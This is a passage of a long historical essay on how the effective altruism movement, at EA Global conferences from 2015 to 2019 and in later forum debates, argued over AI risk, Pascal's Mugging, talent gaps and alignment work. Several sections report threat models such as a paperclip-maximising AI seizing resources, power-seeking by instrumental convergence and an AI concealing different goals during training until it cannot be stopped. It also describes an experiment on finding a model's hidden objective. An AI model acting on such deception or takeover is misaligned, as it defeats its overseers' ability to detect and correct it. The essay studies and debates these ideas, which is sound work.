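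He quoted Bostrom's claim that, even if the estimate of 10^52 future lives has only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10^20 lives. But 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 is 10^30, which is ten billion times more. An error that large would make an estimate of a malaria charity's impact useless, but it doesn't change the conclusion here.

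### The replies

Most effective altruists Matthews knew thought the article was very bad. He found Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, the most persuasive of his critics. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Alexander agreed that Pascal's Mugging was on shaky ground but said that the AI risk movement neither depended on it nor used it very often. He objected mainly to the number 10^-66, which he thought nobody should ever use.

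To show why, Alexander imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence. A tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then blows across his face, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election. He has also won the Powerball lottery for the second time running. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10^-65. Anyone who says a donation to AI safety has a 10^-66 chance of working is therefore calling success ten times less likely than that story.

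Alexander shows that people can't keep lowering a probability just to avoid a conclusion they dislike, but he doesn't resolve the wizard example. If 10^-66 is too low a probability for any claim a sane person might consider, it is also too low for the wizard's claim, and any chance above 10^-52 makes the spell worth buying. A donor also needs to consider the chance that a donation raises the risk of disaster, as well as the chance that it averts one. The difference between the two can be arbitrarily close to zero, or negative, even when neither chance is tiny.

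In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), Ryan Carey argued that Matthews had misstated the case. MIRI had rejected Pascal's Mugging years before. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had invented the puzzle and presented it as an unsolved problem, not as advice. More importantly, Carey thought the chance of success wasn't tiny. AI researchers' median estimate was even odds of human-level AI at some point between 2035 and 2050. Carey wrote that Matthews had given reasons to be unsure about AI, and that someone who is unsure should guess nearer to 50% than to 10^-50.

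Carey also quoted Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, as saying that a campaign volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging a US presidential election. Wiblin added that people may doubt that the candidates differ enough to make volunteering worthwhile, but nobody calls a small chance of a large effect absurd in principle.

With odds of that kind, the case for donating doesn't depend on 10^52 future people. If, for illustration, a billion dollars of research lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, and each dollar contributed equally, a $1,000 donation would lower it by 10^-8. Carey put the number of people alive at 8 billion, so the donation would save 80 of them in expectation. The one percentage point is invented, and Matthews's complaint about invented probabilities fully applies to it. But people can debate it using evidence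 about how soon AI might arrive and whether the research is making progress.

A commenter on the post asked for that evidence, saying sceptics would need to see that human-level AI was likely to lead to superintelligence, that the result would probably be bad, and that anyone had a credible chance of changing it. Carey answered that the last point was harder to demonstrate. He cited some theoretical results, millions of dollars in donations, a popular book and meetings with governments, but admitted that none of this yet showed how to build a safe AI.

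Carey found the charge of self-interest easier to answer. He said critics call people who worry about AI uninformed if they aren't computer scientists and self-serving if they are. His example was Stuart Russell, who was already a professor of AI when he began to take the danger seriously.

Another attendee backed Matthews's account in the comments, pointing out that it never accused MIRI of relying on tiny probabilities. Matthews had said that many people in Mountain View answered him that way, and the attendee had had a similar experience. MIRI's official position could easily differ from what attendees said in conversation, and a recording of a MIRI speaker would show only the official position. The argument continued after the criticism. Two years later, Allan Dafoe gave his figure of one ten-trillionth on stage at EA Global.

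Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism answered the broader charge that the movement was abandoning the poor. *Effective altruism is a big tent* (2015) gives the views of Michelle Hutchinson and one colleague, though several others contributed. Hutchinson and her colleague said that people focused on AI were a minority and listed organisations, including GiveWell and Giving What We Can, that still worked mainly on global poverty. They noted that just before the AI panel, the audience could have heard Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy. They called it "not defensible" to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty. They argued that even someone who cares mostly about the long run has reason to help, since healthier people learn and produce more. They conceded that the movement should be more diverse and that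 there was some truth in Matthews's charge of self-congratulation.

Hutchinson and her colleague were describing the whole movement, and Matthews was describing the people he met in one place over one weekend, so both accounts can be correct. Surveys are a better guide to how many members gave priority to AI. Hutchinson and her colleague could not show, and did not try to show, that nobody in Mountain View had called poverty a rounding error.

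One member who agreed with Matthews went further, writing in a comment that global poverty "genuinely is increasingly marginalised and dismissed" as a cause, and that talk about it often served to bring in recruits whom others could then direct towards existential risk. The commenter favoured poverty charities and declined to name the people responsible. Because a visa problem had kept the commenter from attending the conference, the comment is testimony about the movement in general and doesn't add to Matthews's account of what he saw in California.

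William MacAskill had noticed something similar in 2012, when he wrote in a forum post that new members tended to start with poverty or animals and were then often convinced by the arguments about existential risk. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* quotes the post as evidence of deception. By itself, the quotation describes people changing their minds, which could happen without anyone planning it. It also shows that the move towards existential risk was under way before the first conference.

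In a 2015 talk, Kaufman concluded that building the movement came first, and that global poverty was the best of the causes that help people directly. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022), he wrote that he was no longer happy with how he had treated existential risk in the talk.

### Eldred in San Francisco, 2017

Christopher Eldred, who wanted to write about AI policy, went to EA Global in San Francisco in 2017 and described it on his blog. He felt overdressed in a sports coat made of sweatshirt fabric. He had hoped for cheap white wine at the opening reception but found only soft drinks, and after a few conversations he understood why nobody had bothered with alcohol. He wrote that the event was "more like a religious gathering", where people were more than casually curious. Being an effective altruist was a large part of who most of them were, and they were excited to meet one another.

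The talks at EA Global impressed him. Three people from the Future of Humanity Institute spoke, as did engineers from DeepMind, and he thought the speakers were among the best qualified in the world on AI. The following Tuesday he went to a US Chamber of Commerce panel on AI and government, where the panellists restated vague worries about automation, biased algorithms and superintelligence without explaining how they were connected. He felt he had learned very little there, unlike at EA Global.

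Even so, the focus on existential risk "did feel a bit alien" to him. Most people he talked to worried about machines with human-level intelligence. He thought such machines were possible in theory but not close, and he preferred to work on the effects of AI that already existed or would exist soon.

Eldred chose sessions on his own subject, so his report is more useful for its tone than as a measure of how much of the programme was about AI. Matthews had met people who dismissed the alternatives, whereas Eldred met friendly experts and left with more respect for them than he had for the business panel. Neither man was persuaded. Matthews objected mainly to the reasoning, while Eldred's main objection was that the technology was too far off, which later events could test.

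### Matthews changes his mind, 2026

Matthews published his retraction on the EA Forum on 15 April 2026. He wrote that it was now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong, and that his mistake was not taking seriously a technology that didn't yet exist. He had disliked anything that sounded like futurism, and had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these groups were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it.

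Matthews remembers meeting three people in Mountain View whose careers benefited from taking AI seriously. Chris Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the personality of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he talked to. After eleven years, people who became well known are easier to recall than people who gave up on AI or backed another technology that failed, so the three are a poor sample of the bets that attendees made.

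Matthews also discloses a professional connection. He left journalism and now works for Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which had taken an interest in AI risk by 2015. Anyone can check whether AI has advanced as he says. His greater trust in the people who predicted it is harder to separate from his new job, though that doesn't make him insincere. He doesn't accept everything they forecast, and is still extremely sceptical of 30% annual economic growth, which he says he would have dismissed outright in 2015.

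In 2015 journalists could report what they heard at EA Global on the record. Matthews says in the essay that this rule "got changed for all subsequent events due to my actions". He doesn't say who changed it or what replaced it, and the explanation is his own. If he is right, one critical article made similar articles harder to write. Accounts of EA Global from 2016 onwards would then come more often from committed members and from people like Eldred, who wrote for their own readers. A scarcity of press complaints about AI in those years would be weak evidence that attendees had stopped complaining.

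Matthews conceded less in 2026 than his apology might suggest. He had been wrong about how fast the technology would improve, but that doesn't make the argument from 10^52 lives sound. Someone who relied on it would have given the same advice if AI research had stalled in 2016, since any chance above zero was enough. Events instead vindicated those who, like Carey, had claimed that the chance was substantial.

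The AI safety community could have been right about AI progress without its work doing any good. A long-standing sceptic wrote on the forum that they saw no clear evidence that the AI safety movement had changed the course of AI for the better, while admitting that they knew little about what AI safety researchers do and did not want to concede a mistake. The sceptic argued that films had made the danger familiar decades earlier, that companies selling AI would want to understand and control their products anyway, and that effective altruists might have achieved more had they stuck to malaria nets and helping caged hens. Another commenter, who had once considered AI a "nothingburger" and a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 ludicrously optimistic, was inclined to agree with Matthews. For this commenter, accepting that the community had been right about progress was already a huge change of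 mind, and whether it had reduced the risk was a separate debate.

Others answered the sceptic with examples. One cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model from outside, failed. The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, which is easy and provides little evidence about curing a patient. Another person listed better-staffed government institutes, independent testing organisations and training programmes. A third objected that these were all intermediate steps, and that the sceptic had asked whether such steps made anyone safer and whether they would have happened anyway.

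henryaj, who joined the movement in about 2013, gives a harsher answer in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, arguing that effective altruists helped to create the danger they had foreseen. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early members, helped to invent a method of training models on human feedback. They intended it as a safety technique, but it turned out to be essential for making useful chatbots. Others worked out how predictably models improve with size, which made it less risky for companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Amodei then co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced models. henryaj compares effective altruists to virologists who were right that viruses are dangerous and may have caused a pandemic by studying them, but admits that all of this might have happened without the movement.

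Two of Matthews's three examples, Olah and Askell, made their careers at Anthropic. He calls the work of the people he met "incredibly impactful", and henryaj could agree, because harmful work can also be impactful. One forum commenter pointed to a benefit that doesn't depend on whether the safety research worked. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the commenter put at about $37.8 billion, and some of it may go to global health and animal welfare, the causes Matthews had feared the movement would abandon.

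## Talks that questioned the case for AI

In 2015 a visiting journalist made the best-known criticism of AI's place at EA Global. In 2018 Ben Garfinkel, who worked on AI himself, made one from the stage in London. Garfinkel had been a researcher at CEA before he moved to FHI, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, where he studied AI governance. His talk "created a stir", according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

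Garfinkel began *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* by describing how much the movement had committed to AI, which was less than Matthews's report from Mountain View might suggest. About 5% of grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, the movement's leading funder, targeted risks from AI. Individual members gave only a small share of their donations to it, and in surveys most did not rank it as the top cause. But 80,000 Hours and CEA were promoting AI careers, members liked to talk about AI, and more of them seemed to be changing careers for it than for most other causes. Garfinkel thought the commitment might grow and that it was a good time to check whether the original reasons for it still held.

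### The Englishman of 1780

Garfinkel started with an argument he thought many people found intuitive. Our effect on future generations matters most. Technology will probably make the future very different from the present, and AI is likely to bring some of the largest changes. So working on AI is a good way to influence the future.

Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion followed. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wants the industrial revolution to go well for people living today. Industry did transform the world, but it's hard to name anything this man could have done that would have had a lasting and predictable benefit. Garfinkel thought the same was true of people in the early days of the wheel, steel or electricity.

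The Englishman lacked leverage, by which Garfinkel meant finding something that could turn out well or badly and would then foreseeably stay that way far into the future. The need for leverage is a problem for the argument from the size of the future, because if the effects of someone's work disappear within a century, the vast number of people who live later adds very little to its value.

An audience member objected that AI, unlike a steam engine, solves problems itself. Garfinkel partly agreed. He said people might hand more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back, which he found fairly plausible over a very long period. But if the handover took a thousand years, he doubted that anyone in 2018 could do much to determine how it went.

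Two readers of the transcript on the EA Forum gave Garfinkel other reasons to think AI was unlike industry. One wrote that an AI accident might kill everyone, that research and policy could make this less likely, and that only nuclear war and pandemics seemed comparable. This argument depends on whether such an accident is likely, which Garfinkel considered separately. The other reader pointed out that there are many ways to build AI. Wheels have to be round, but several kinds of AI could become powerful, and once companies have adopted one kind they may find it expensive to switch. An early choice could therefore last, though someone would still have to know which kind to favour.

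Garfinkel returned to the comparison two years later in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he took questions on the forum about his podcast interview. He used the beginnings of agriculture to explain why individuals can have so little influence. Early communities competed with one another, so if farming gave one group an advantage, others had to take it up or risk subjugation, even though there is some evidence that people preferred hunting and gathering. AI could be different if a single political community got far ahead of the rest, or if machines made values and institutions more stable than people do. He agreed with a questioner that the comparison with 1780 becomes weaker the faster AI develops. His doubt about leverage therefore depends partly on how fast he expects AI to develop, and someone who expects one project to overtake the whole world within months can reasonably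 reject it.

### Instability, lock-in and accidents

Since importance wasn't enough, Garfinkel looked for specific ways in which work on AI could have a lasting effect. He found three.

The first is instability. Competition between countries for the economic and military benefits of AI could lead to war between great powers. AI might change which countries are strongest, make attack easier than defence, or cause leaders to misjudge their rivals. Unemployment and inequality could damage institutions at home, and terrorists might become able to do much more harm. Garfinkel thought these worries were plausible but so under-researched that nobody could say whether AI would be destabilising. He also doubted that a mid-sized war would make much difference to the distant future. He called this perspective "somewhat callous", and the objection matters only to longtermists, because anyone who cares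 about people alive today has reason enough to prevent such a war.

Lock-in means that a decision about the design or governance of AI becomes permanent. People who worry about it point to the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War, which have shaped events ever since. Garfinkel replied that very few choices last for centuries. The main exceptions are the major religions, and even where something has lasted, people could rarely have predicted whether it would turn out well. It's also hard to know what to make permanent when everything else will change. He didn't expect any irreversible decisions about AI soon, even if progress was rapid, though he acknowledged that others might disagree.

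Garfinkel spent longest on accidents. Engineers already had trouble making AI systems behave as intended in all circumstances, and he recommended a paper on this by Dario Amodei and others, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The trouble could get worse as people give more powerful systems more to do, and at the extreme, a failure might derail civilisation. He took the engineering problems seriously but was much less satisfied with the arguments for the extreme case.

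### The paperclip factory

In the best-known version of that case, a factory owner acquires a superintelligent machine with a slot for goals. He writes "maximize paperclip production" on a piece of paper and inserts it. The machine works out that it can make the most paperclips by taking over all the world's resources, and it is too capable for anyone to stop.

Garfinkel thought that most writing on catastrophic accidents told a story like this, and that there was surprisingly little such writing. Nearly all of it was Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, plus some shorter pieces by others. Most of these authors wrote before the rise of deep learning, the now-dominant method of training large neural networks on data. They relied on thought experiments and vague concepts such as "optimization power". Many AI researchers who saw a summary of the argument found it implausible,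 and he thought this deserved weight. But hardly any sceptical experts had written a point-by-point rebuttal.

He also had three objections to the story itself, although he warned his audience that he was not a technical researcher.

- A single system suddenly becomes far more capable than every other system and every human. Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect such a jump.
- The machine becomes highly capable first and gets its goal afterwards. In machine learning at the time, developers usually did the reverse. They chose a goal or a way of giving feedback, and the system became more capable as it trained.
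- Human preferences are so complicated that the machine misunderstands them. Yet people had trained machines to recognise faces and fly helicopters, and nobody can write down exact rules for either.

The second objection drew the most detailed reply on the forum. A reader told Garfinkel that he had misread the classic texts. According to the reader, the sudden jump in those texts comes from an AI that helps to improve AI, so it is already pursuing goals before it becomes superintelligent, and the slot in the machine was only an illustration. The reader added that an accident could happen whether the goals or the superintelligence came first, so the order didn't affect whether AI safety deserved priority.

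A second reader disagreed, arguing that a machine already good at learning complicated things is more likely to understand what its programmers want. The first reader answered that a system with any goals other than human ones would be dangerous, even if it understood its programmers. This argument is stronger than the paperclip story, but it needs a different kind of support, namely an explanation of why training would produce a system with the wrong goals when its developers are trying to prevent that.

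### "Head and shoulders above"

Despite these doubts, Garfinkel recommended working on AI. He knew of no cause that offered a high assurance of improving the long-term future. AI safety and governance at least offered plausible ways to do so, which he said put them "head and shoulders above most areas you might choose to work in". He also considered them extraordinarily neglected, estimating that probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on them with the very long term in mind.

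When asked whether other causes had more decisive arguments, Garfinkel said he thought nuclear war and pandemics had a clearer minimum case. Nuclear war has nearly happened before, he reasoned, so it could plausibly happen in the next century, and it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover. He could not give a similar lower limit for AI, but thought AI was probably or possibly still the most promising area.

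Garfinkel did not accept every sceptical argument either. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Garfinkel found the comparison unpersuasive because nobody could be confident that important developments were more than 30 years away.

Garfinkel asked his listeners for criticism. He wanted people to interview those who worried about AI and write down their reasons, many of which had never been published. He told a sceptical doctoral student in machine learning that even simple blog posts would help. When someone asked what governments should do, he favoured more expertise and better contact with industry but hesitated to recommend any substantial policy. A year earlier, Dafoe had told his audience that AI governance could use almost every skill. Garfinkel, who studied the same field, thought that one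 of the most useful tasks in it might be to find out how much of the movement's effort it deserved.

### Justification drift

Toward the end of the talk, Garfinkel warned about what he called "justification drift", in which a community stays as interested in AI as ever while its reasons change. He compared it to a car's check engine light, a sign that people may have decided on the conclusion and are looking for arguments to support it.

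He thought effective altruists were at particular risk because AI is fun to discuss and is a surprising answer to the question of what matters most. Sceptical experts rarely take the time to explain their objections, and other people may fear looking ignorant if they object. Anyone trying to influence the distant future also has to wait a very long time to find out whether they succeeded.

But people also change their reasons when they learn something. Suppose a resident opposes a new road because of the noise. Engineers show that it will be quiet, and the resident now objects that it will harm newts. The resident has learned something if a survey has just found the newts. But if everyone already knew about them, and the resident is as opposed to the road as before, the opposition probably never depended much on the noise. So it helps to ask whether the new reason came from new evidence,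 and whether anyone's confidence fell when the old reason failed.

During questions, Garfinkel said that his own reasons had drifted to some extent. Concern about accidents had first drawn him to AI, and by 2018 he emphasized instability relatively more. He had also met technical researchers who no longer relied on a sudden jump but still feared a catastrophic accident. On the forum, the reader who had defended the relevance of misunderstood goals said that dropping them from the argument also sounded a bit like justification drift.

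Garfinkel became less worried about AI risk. In 2020 he put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. A reader recalled from the podcast that his estimate had dropped by an order of magnitude, which would put the earlier figure at 1 to 10%, and Garfinkel replied that those numbers sounded reasonable. He continued to give AI a high priority. This can be consistent, because if the catastrophe killed everyone, even a 0.1% chance would mean 8 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. Someone can therefore become ten times less worried and still give the same career advice, so a historian couldn't detect the change from the advice alone.

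### Growing interest without new arguments

At EA Global in San Francisco that year, Wiblin raised almost the opposite puzzle with Nick Beckstead. According to the transcript in *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)*, Wiblin said the movement had turned towards existential risk since 2012 without discovering many new arguments. He said people had become more confident, or more willing to bet on an unusual view, and asked whether they should have done so earlier.

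Beckstead regretted that the effective altruism movement hadn't spent money sooner to build up the field of AI risk. Progress in AI had become more tangible, but he believed the case had already been good enough before then. He included himself among the people who had held back, and remembered thinking "Wow, that's pretty crazy" and wondering how others would react.

Beckstead's answer is a reasonable explanation if the early arguments were sound. But a movement could also become more confident because its members keep hearing the same arguments from people they respect. Garfinkel examined the arguments a few months later and found them incomplete. Both men thought effective altruists should work on AI, but Beckstead mainly regretted that they had been too timid, while Garfinkel feared they had been too easily satisfied with the arguments.

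Wiblin recalled people claiming that the usual work on poverty and animals also happened to be the best way to help the long-term future, which seemed to him a rationalisation for changing nothing. Beckstead then said that if he tried to do what was best in a universe that might contain infinite value, he would do much the same work on catastrophic risks as before. "Isn't that really suspicious?" Wiblin asked. They then discussed why it might not be. By Beckstead's calculations, work on AI and pandemics saved lives at about the same cost as the best ways of helping people in general, so the case for it didn't depend on an enormous future. He gave no figures. If he was right, there was a second argument for working on AI, which Garfinkel's doubts about lasting influence didn't affect.

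Beckstead and Wiblin also discussed why so few machine learning researchers had joined the effort. Beckstead thought that fields organise themselves around methods that have worked, and that researchers suspected pseudoscience because many arguments about AI safety were not "shaped like a machine learning paper". Five years earlier, he had advised people to test their views by explaining them to others, and to think twice if only a strange niche agreed. He now thought that people whose views appealed only to such a niche were right more often than he used to believe. He may be right, but a movement that adopts this attitude will find it easier to dismiss outsiders, and Garfinkel thought the movement already lacked outside criticism.

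William MacAskill closed the San Francisco conference with *Why should effective altruists embrace uncertainty?*, a talk about how often people should expect to change their minds. He pointed out that many of the ideas his audience relied on were recent. Probability theory is only a few centuries old, philosophers began serious work on population ethics in the 1980s, and concern about AI safety dated from the early 2000s. He expected the coming decades to bring equally disruptive ideas.

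He also gave examples of effective altruists who had changed their minds. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had once dismissed the movement's "loopy ideas" but later took the long-term future and animals seriously. FHI researchers had regarded advanced nanotechnology as an existential risk, then decided the argument was very much overblown. Eric Drexler, whose work Bostrom drew on in 2014, had promoted the technology for decades as a route to abundance but was no longer sure it would be good. Interest in nanotechnology fell when the argument weakened, as it should if people are not simply defending a conclusion.

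MacAskill's third reason was that many basic questions remained open. Nobody had a good theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which was what Matthews and his critics had argued about, and nobody could predict most of the long-run effects of an action. MacAskill advised his listeners to keep doing research, avoid closing off options, and look for work that seemed good from many points of view, such as reducing the chance of a war between great powers. He did not single AI out for doubt, but someone who followed his advice would have been slower to give up a promising career for any single cause.

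### The interview and the argument about what went wrong

80,000 Hours released Lempel and colleagues' interview with Garfinkel in July 2020, about a year after recording it. Garfinkel expanded on his objection to the idea that AI will improve in sudden jumps. If AI improves gradually, he argued, the first system that can do everything a person can do will arrive in a world already full of very capable systems. Developers should see small failures before large ones, and institutions will have some time to adapt. He warned that people can still handle a problem badly when they see it coming, as with climate change.

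Garfinkel also criticised the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that an AI with almost any final goal might try to take control, because power and resources would usually help it to achieve that goal. Lempel and colleagues quote his reply, which uses aeroplane windows as an analogy. Of the many possible combinations of open and closed windows, only one has every window closed, but that doesn't mean that engineers will build planes with open windows. The result depends on how people choose among the possible designs.

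A questioner on the forum, whom Garfinkel called Elliot, argued that competition would affect the choice. An AI that is willing to seize power can do more than one that isn't, so the first developer to build such a system would have a huge advantage in a race. Engineers have no comparable reason to leave a window open. Elliot also suggested that an AI might appear to share its developers' goals throughout training and reveal its different goals only once it was too powerful to stop.

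Garfinkel thought developers would notice problems earlier. Someone who trains a cleaning robot only to minimise dust will see the mistake before the robot can open a door. A method that tended to make systems deceptive should first produce some failed or harmless attempts at deception. He said this expectation was closely tied to his belief in gradual progress, and that the risk would be higher if capabilities advanced suddenly.

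*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI* is an 80-minute video recorded for an AI safety reading group. It notes that a podcast is harder to analyse critically than an article. Garfinkel had complained that people rarely set out their arguments in a form others could examine, but much of the debate about his own argument took place in audio and video.

The forum discussion then turned from AI to the effective altruism movement. Garfinkel felt that "something went wrong, epistemically". He recalled that a few years earlier, longtermists had thought the danger was very high and that AI might arrive too soon for a doctorate in machine learning to be worthwhile. Since then, people had become less alarmed and their concerns more varied. Garfinkel thought many of the arguments behind this change could have appeared a decade earlier, and some had. He suspected people had deferred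 too much to one another.

Another researcher replied that Garfinkel's memory mostly didn't match theirs. They couldn't recall anyone seriously suggesting that there was no time for a doctorate. They thought few individuals had changed their minds, and that the average view had changed because younger researchers arrived with different views. They did remember exaggerated deference, including long discussions of a cryptic remark someone had heard second-hand. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's.

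Cotton-Barratt's 2017 warning that new students might be too late gives Garfinkel a little support, but it applied to only one of the four scenarios in that talk. The disagreement also affects how to read the conference talks as a series. If their reasons change from year to year, the speakers may have rationalised or learned something, or different people may have given the talks.

### Kidd and Fodor in Australia, 2023

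Five years after Garfinkel's talk, EAGxAustralia held a discussion titled "Is AI an existential risk?". A 56-minute podcast of the event came out under the same title the following June (Kidd and Fodor, 2024). It apparently has no transcript, and its published description consists of the speakers' biographies.

Ryan Kidd co-directed the ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers, and had helped found the London Initiative for Safe AI. James Fodor was a doctoral student with degrees in physics, economics and neuroscience and an interest in global poverty and animal welfare. Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence* had set out Bostrom's argument as a series of premises and criticised them one at a time, the kind of response Garfinkel had found missing. In 2020 a forum user who collected estimates of existential risk told Garfinkel that his was the second lowest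 they had found, after Fodor's.

The biographies also fit Garfinkel's worry about feedback. Sceptics usually have to find time for AI risk around other work, whereas believers can make a career of it. Kidd and Fodor were both committed effective altruists, but Kidd worked on AI safety professionally and Fodor criticised it alongside other research.

The discussion took place at a regional conference, where audiences tend to be newer to the movement. This is consistent with organisers continuing to present the basic question to people who hadn't settled it, even as speakers elsewhere took the answer for granted. But a single session is weak evidence, and whether AI is an existential risk is a narrower question than whether it should take priority over malaria.

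### Garfinkel's objections in 2026

In 2018, Garfinkel spoke partly about gaps in the literature, and later work has filled some of them. The reading list for a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, includes Joe Carlsmith's report *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* and Garfinkel's review of it.

The language models of 2025 and 2026 support Garfinkel's view that machines can learn things nobody knows how to specify. A user can ask for a tactful letter to a landlord without defining tact. About four years after the talk, a reader returned to the forum thread about Garfinkel to mention a method Anthropic was using, in which a chatbot rewrites its own answers to be more ethical and then trains on the rewrites. Disaster now seems unlikely to begin with a machine misunderstanding a simple request for paperclips. But a system can understand what people want without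 being disposed to do it, so the reader who said that any non-human goals would be dangerous could still be right.

Garfinkel's point about the order of training has held up less well. Developers now train a language model to predict text, which gives it a wide range of abilities, and only then train it to behave as they wish. Users give it tasks after that. This sequence is closer to the story he criticised than to the machine learning he described, although developers can test and retrain the model along the way.

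The evidence so far favours his view on sudden jumps. Competing companies have released better models in a series of steps, and no single system has suddenly moved far ahead of all the others. But in the classic argument, the jump would come when AI takes over the work of improving AI, so steady progress while people still direct that work can't rule it out.

It's less clear that developers will notice deception in time. In the hidden-objective experiment discussed in the replies to Matthews's retraction, only the teams that could look inside the model found the objective. So early warning may depend on who has access to a system as well as on how gradually it improves.

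Garfinkel's figure of fewer than a hundred people is out of date, partly because of programmes like Kidd's. Each newcomer to a larger field probably adds less, which weakens one of Garfinkel's two reasons for ranking AI above other causes.

Garfinkel had already granted that AI would change the world, so having more capable models doesn't resolve his question about the Englishman in 1780. The example henryaj raised, training on human feedback, is more relevant because a few people working early did affect how the technology developed. But Garfinkel's standard also requires them to have foreseen whether their effect would be good, and effective altruists still disagree about whether it was.

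## Talks that asked for careers in technical safety research

Garfinkel asked his audience in 2018 whether the case for focusing on AI was sound. Speakers on technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers intend, tended to assume that listeners already accepted that case. They explained which problems researchers were working on and how a newcomer might choose among them. Dafoe also ended his Boston talk by inviting people into a field, but he first spent much of the talk on why they should care.

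By then the movement's careers charity, 80,000 Hours, had been arguing for several years that AI safety was shorter of people than of money.

### People or money

The argument appeared in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), three months after the conference on Google's campus. 80,000 Hours called a cause short of a kind of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than a donation equal to the worker's salary. Suppose a researcher earns $80,000 a year and her director would rather keep her than receive $800,000. Her institute needs people, and someone earning to give who donates $80,000 a year helps it only about a tenth as much as she does.

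80,000 Hours argued that AI safety was short of researchers more than money, and its evidence was mostly recent grants. Bostrom's institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had raised large sums and might not find enough good researchers to spend them on. After Elon Musk gave his $10 million, Open Philanthropy added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. 80,000 Hours also knew of other major funders, some of them billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but didn't think there were enough capable people to do it. Higher salaries wouldn't help much, because the training took years and few people were interested.

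In a footnote, 80,000 Hours gave a further reason, which it called especially uncertain. Because the research questions were vague and progress was hard to judge from day to day, an institute would have to trust its staff to care about the result. 80,000 Hours therefore thought that, in practice, only people who cared deeply about existential risk were worth hiring. If so, an effective altruism conference was one of the few good places to recruit. The requirement would also create much of the shortage, since few candidates would meet it even if there were many good computer scientists.

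The evidence had other weaknesses. Readers couldn't check what unnamed billionaires wanted. Some funders were holding back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on AI safety, so they may not have wanted to pay for more researchers. 80,000 Hours also had an interest in the conclusion, since it gave career advice and hoped to play a major role in matching people to jobs. It did admit that money has advantages, since anyone can give it and donating 30% of your income to a cause is much easier than spending 30% of your working week on it. It also said that money was scarcer in the campaign against factory farming, which had plenty of keen volunteers but not enough funds to hire them.

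Many people who followed the advice couldn't get a job. One of them applied for 20 positions in 12 months without an offer, and described the experience under a pseudonym in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The applicant summed up the movement's message as "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you." They would have chosen their applications more carefully, and looked sooner for other ways to do good, if they had known how competitive the jobs were. The positions were in longtermism, movement-building and work such as grant-making, so the post is poor evidence about technical research. It's also one person's experience, as the applicant acknowledged.

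A field can be short of researchers even when many people want to join it. A laboratory that needs an experienced machine learning researcher may turn away a hundred enthusiastic philosophy graduates and still not fill the post. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) made this point by comparing talent to tools, where it matters a great deal which one you're missing. 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame for the confusion about talent gaps and said that problems are rarely short of talent in general, only of specific skills. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd added that the organisation had chosen its priority problems partly because they lacked certain kinds of people.

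The correction is sensible, but it doesn't remove the difficulty for a speaker. A broad appeal helps an employer, because one of the extra applicants may be the right one, but the others each lose weeks on applications. A speaker who tells a hall of students that AI safety needs people can be right about the field and still give most of them bad advice. The broad claim has persisted. In a forum discussion recent enough to mention the Pause AI campaign, a reader of *Survey of AI safety* picked out the statement that talent, not funding, was the field's "binding constraint".

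### Christiano's map, 2019

Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, gave an overview of the work at EA Global in 2019, titled "Current work in AI alignment". He uses "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to try to do what people want. In *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano (2019) describes the talk as an account of how alignment fits into the larger job of "making AI go well", and how his own work fits into alignment. He often wished people were clearer about such distinctions.

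A summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, posted under Christiano's note, explains his main slide. He divided the job into alignment, competence, and coping with AI's effects on the world. A cat-sitting robot, for example, would be misaligned if it ignored the cat because it was trying to run up its owner's electricity bill. It would be incompetent if it tried to make the cat happy by bringing it lilies, which are poisonous to cats. If such robots did the work perfectly and put every cat-sitter out of a job, society would have to cope with the effects.

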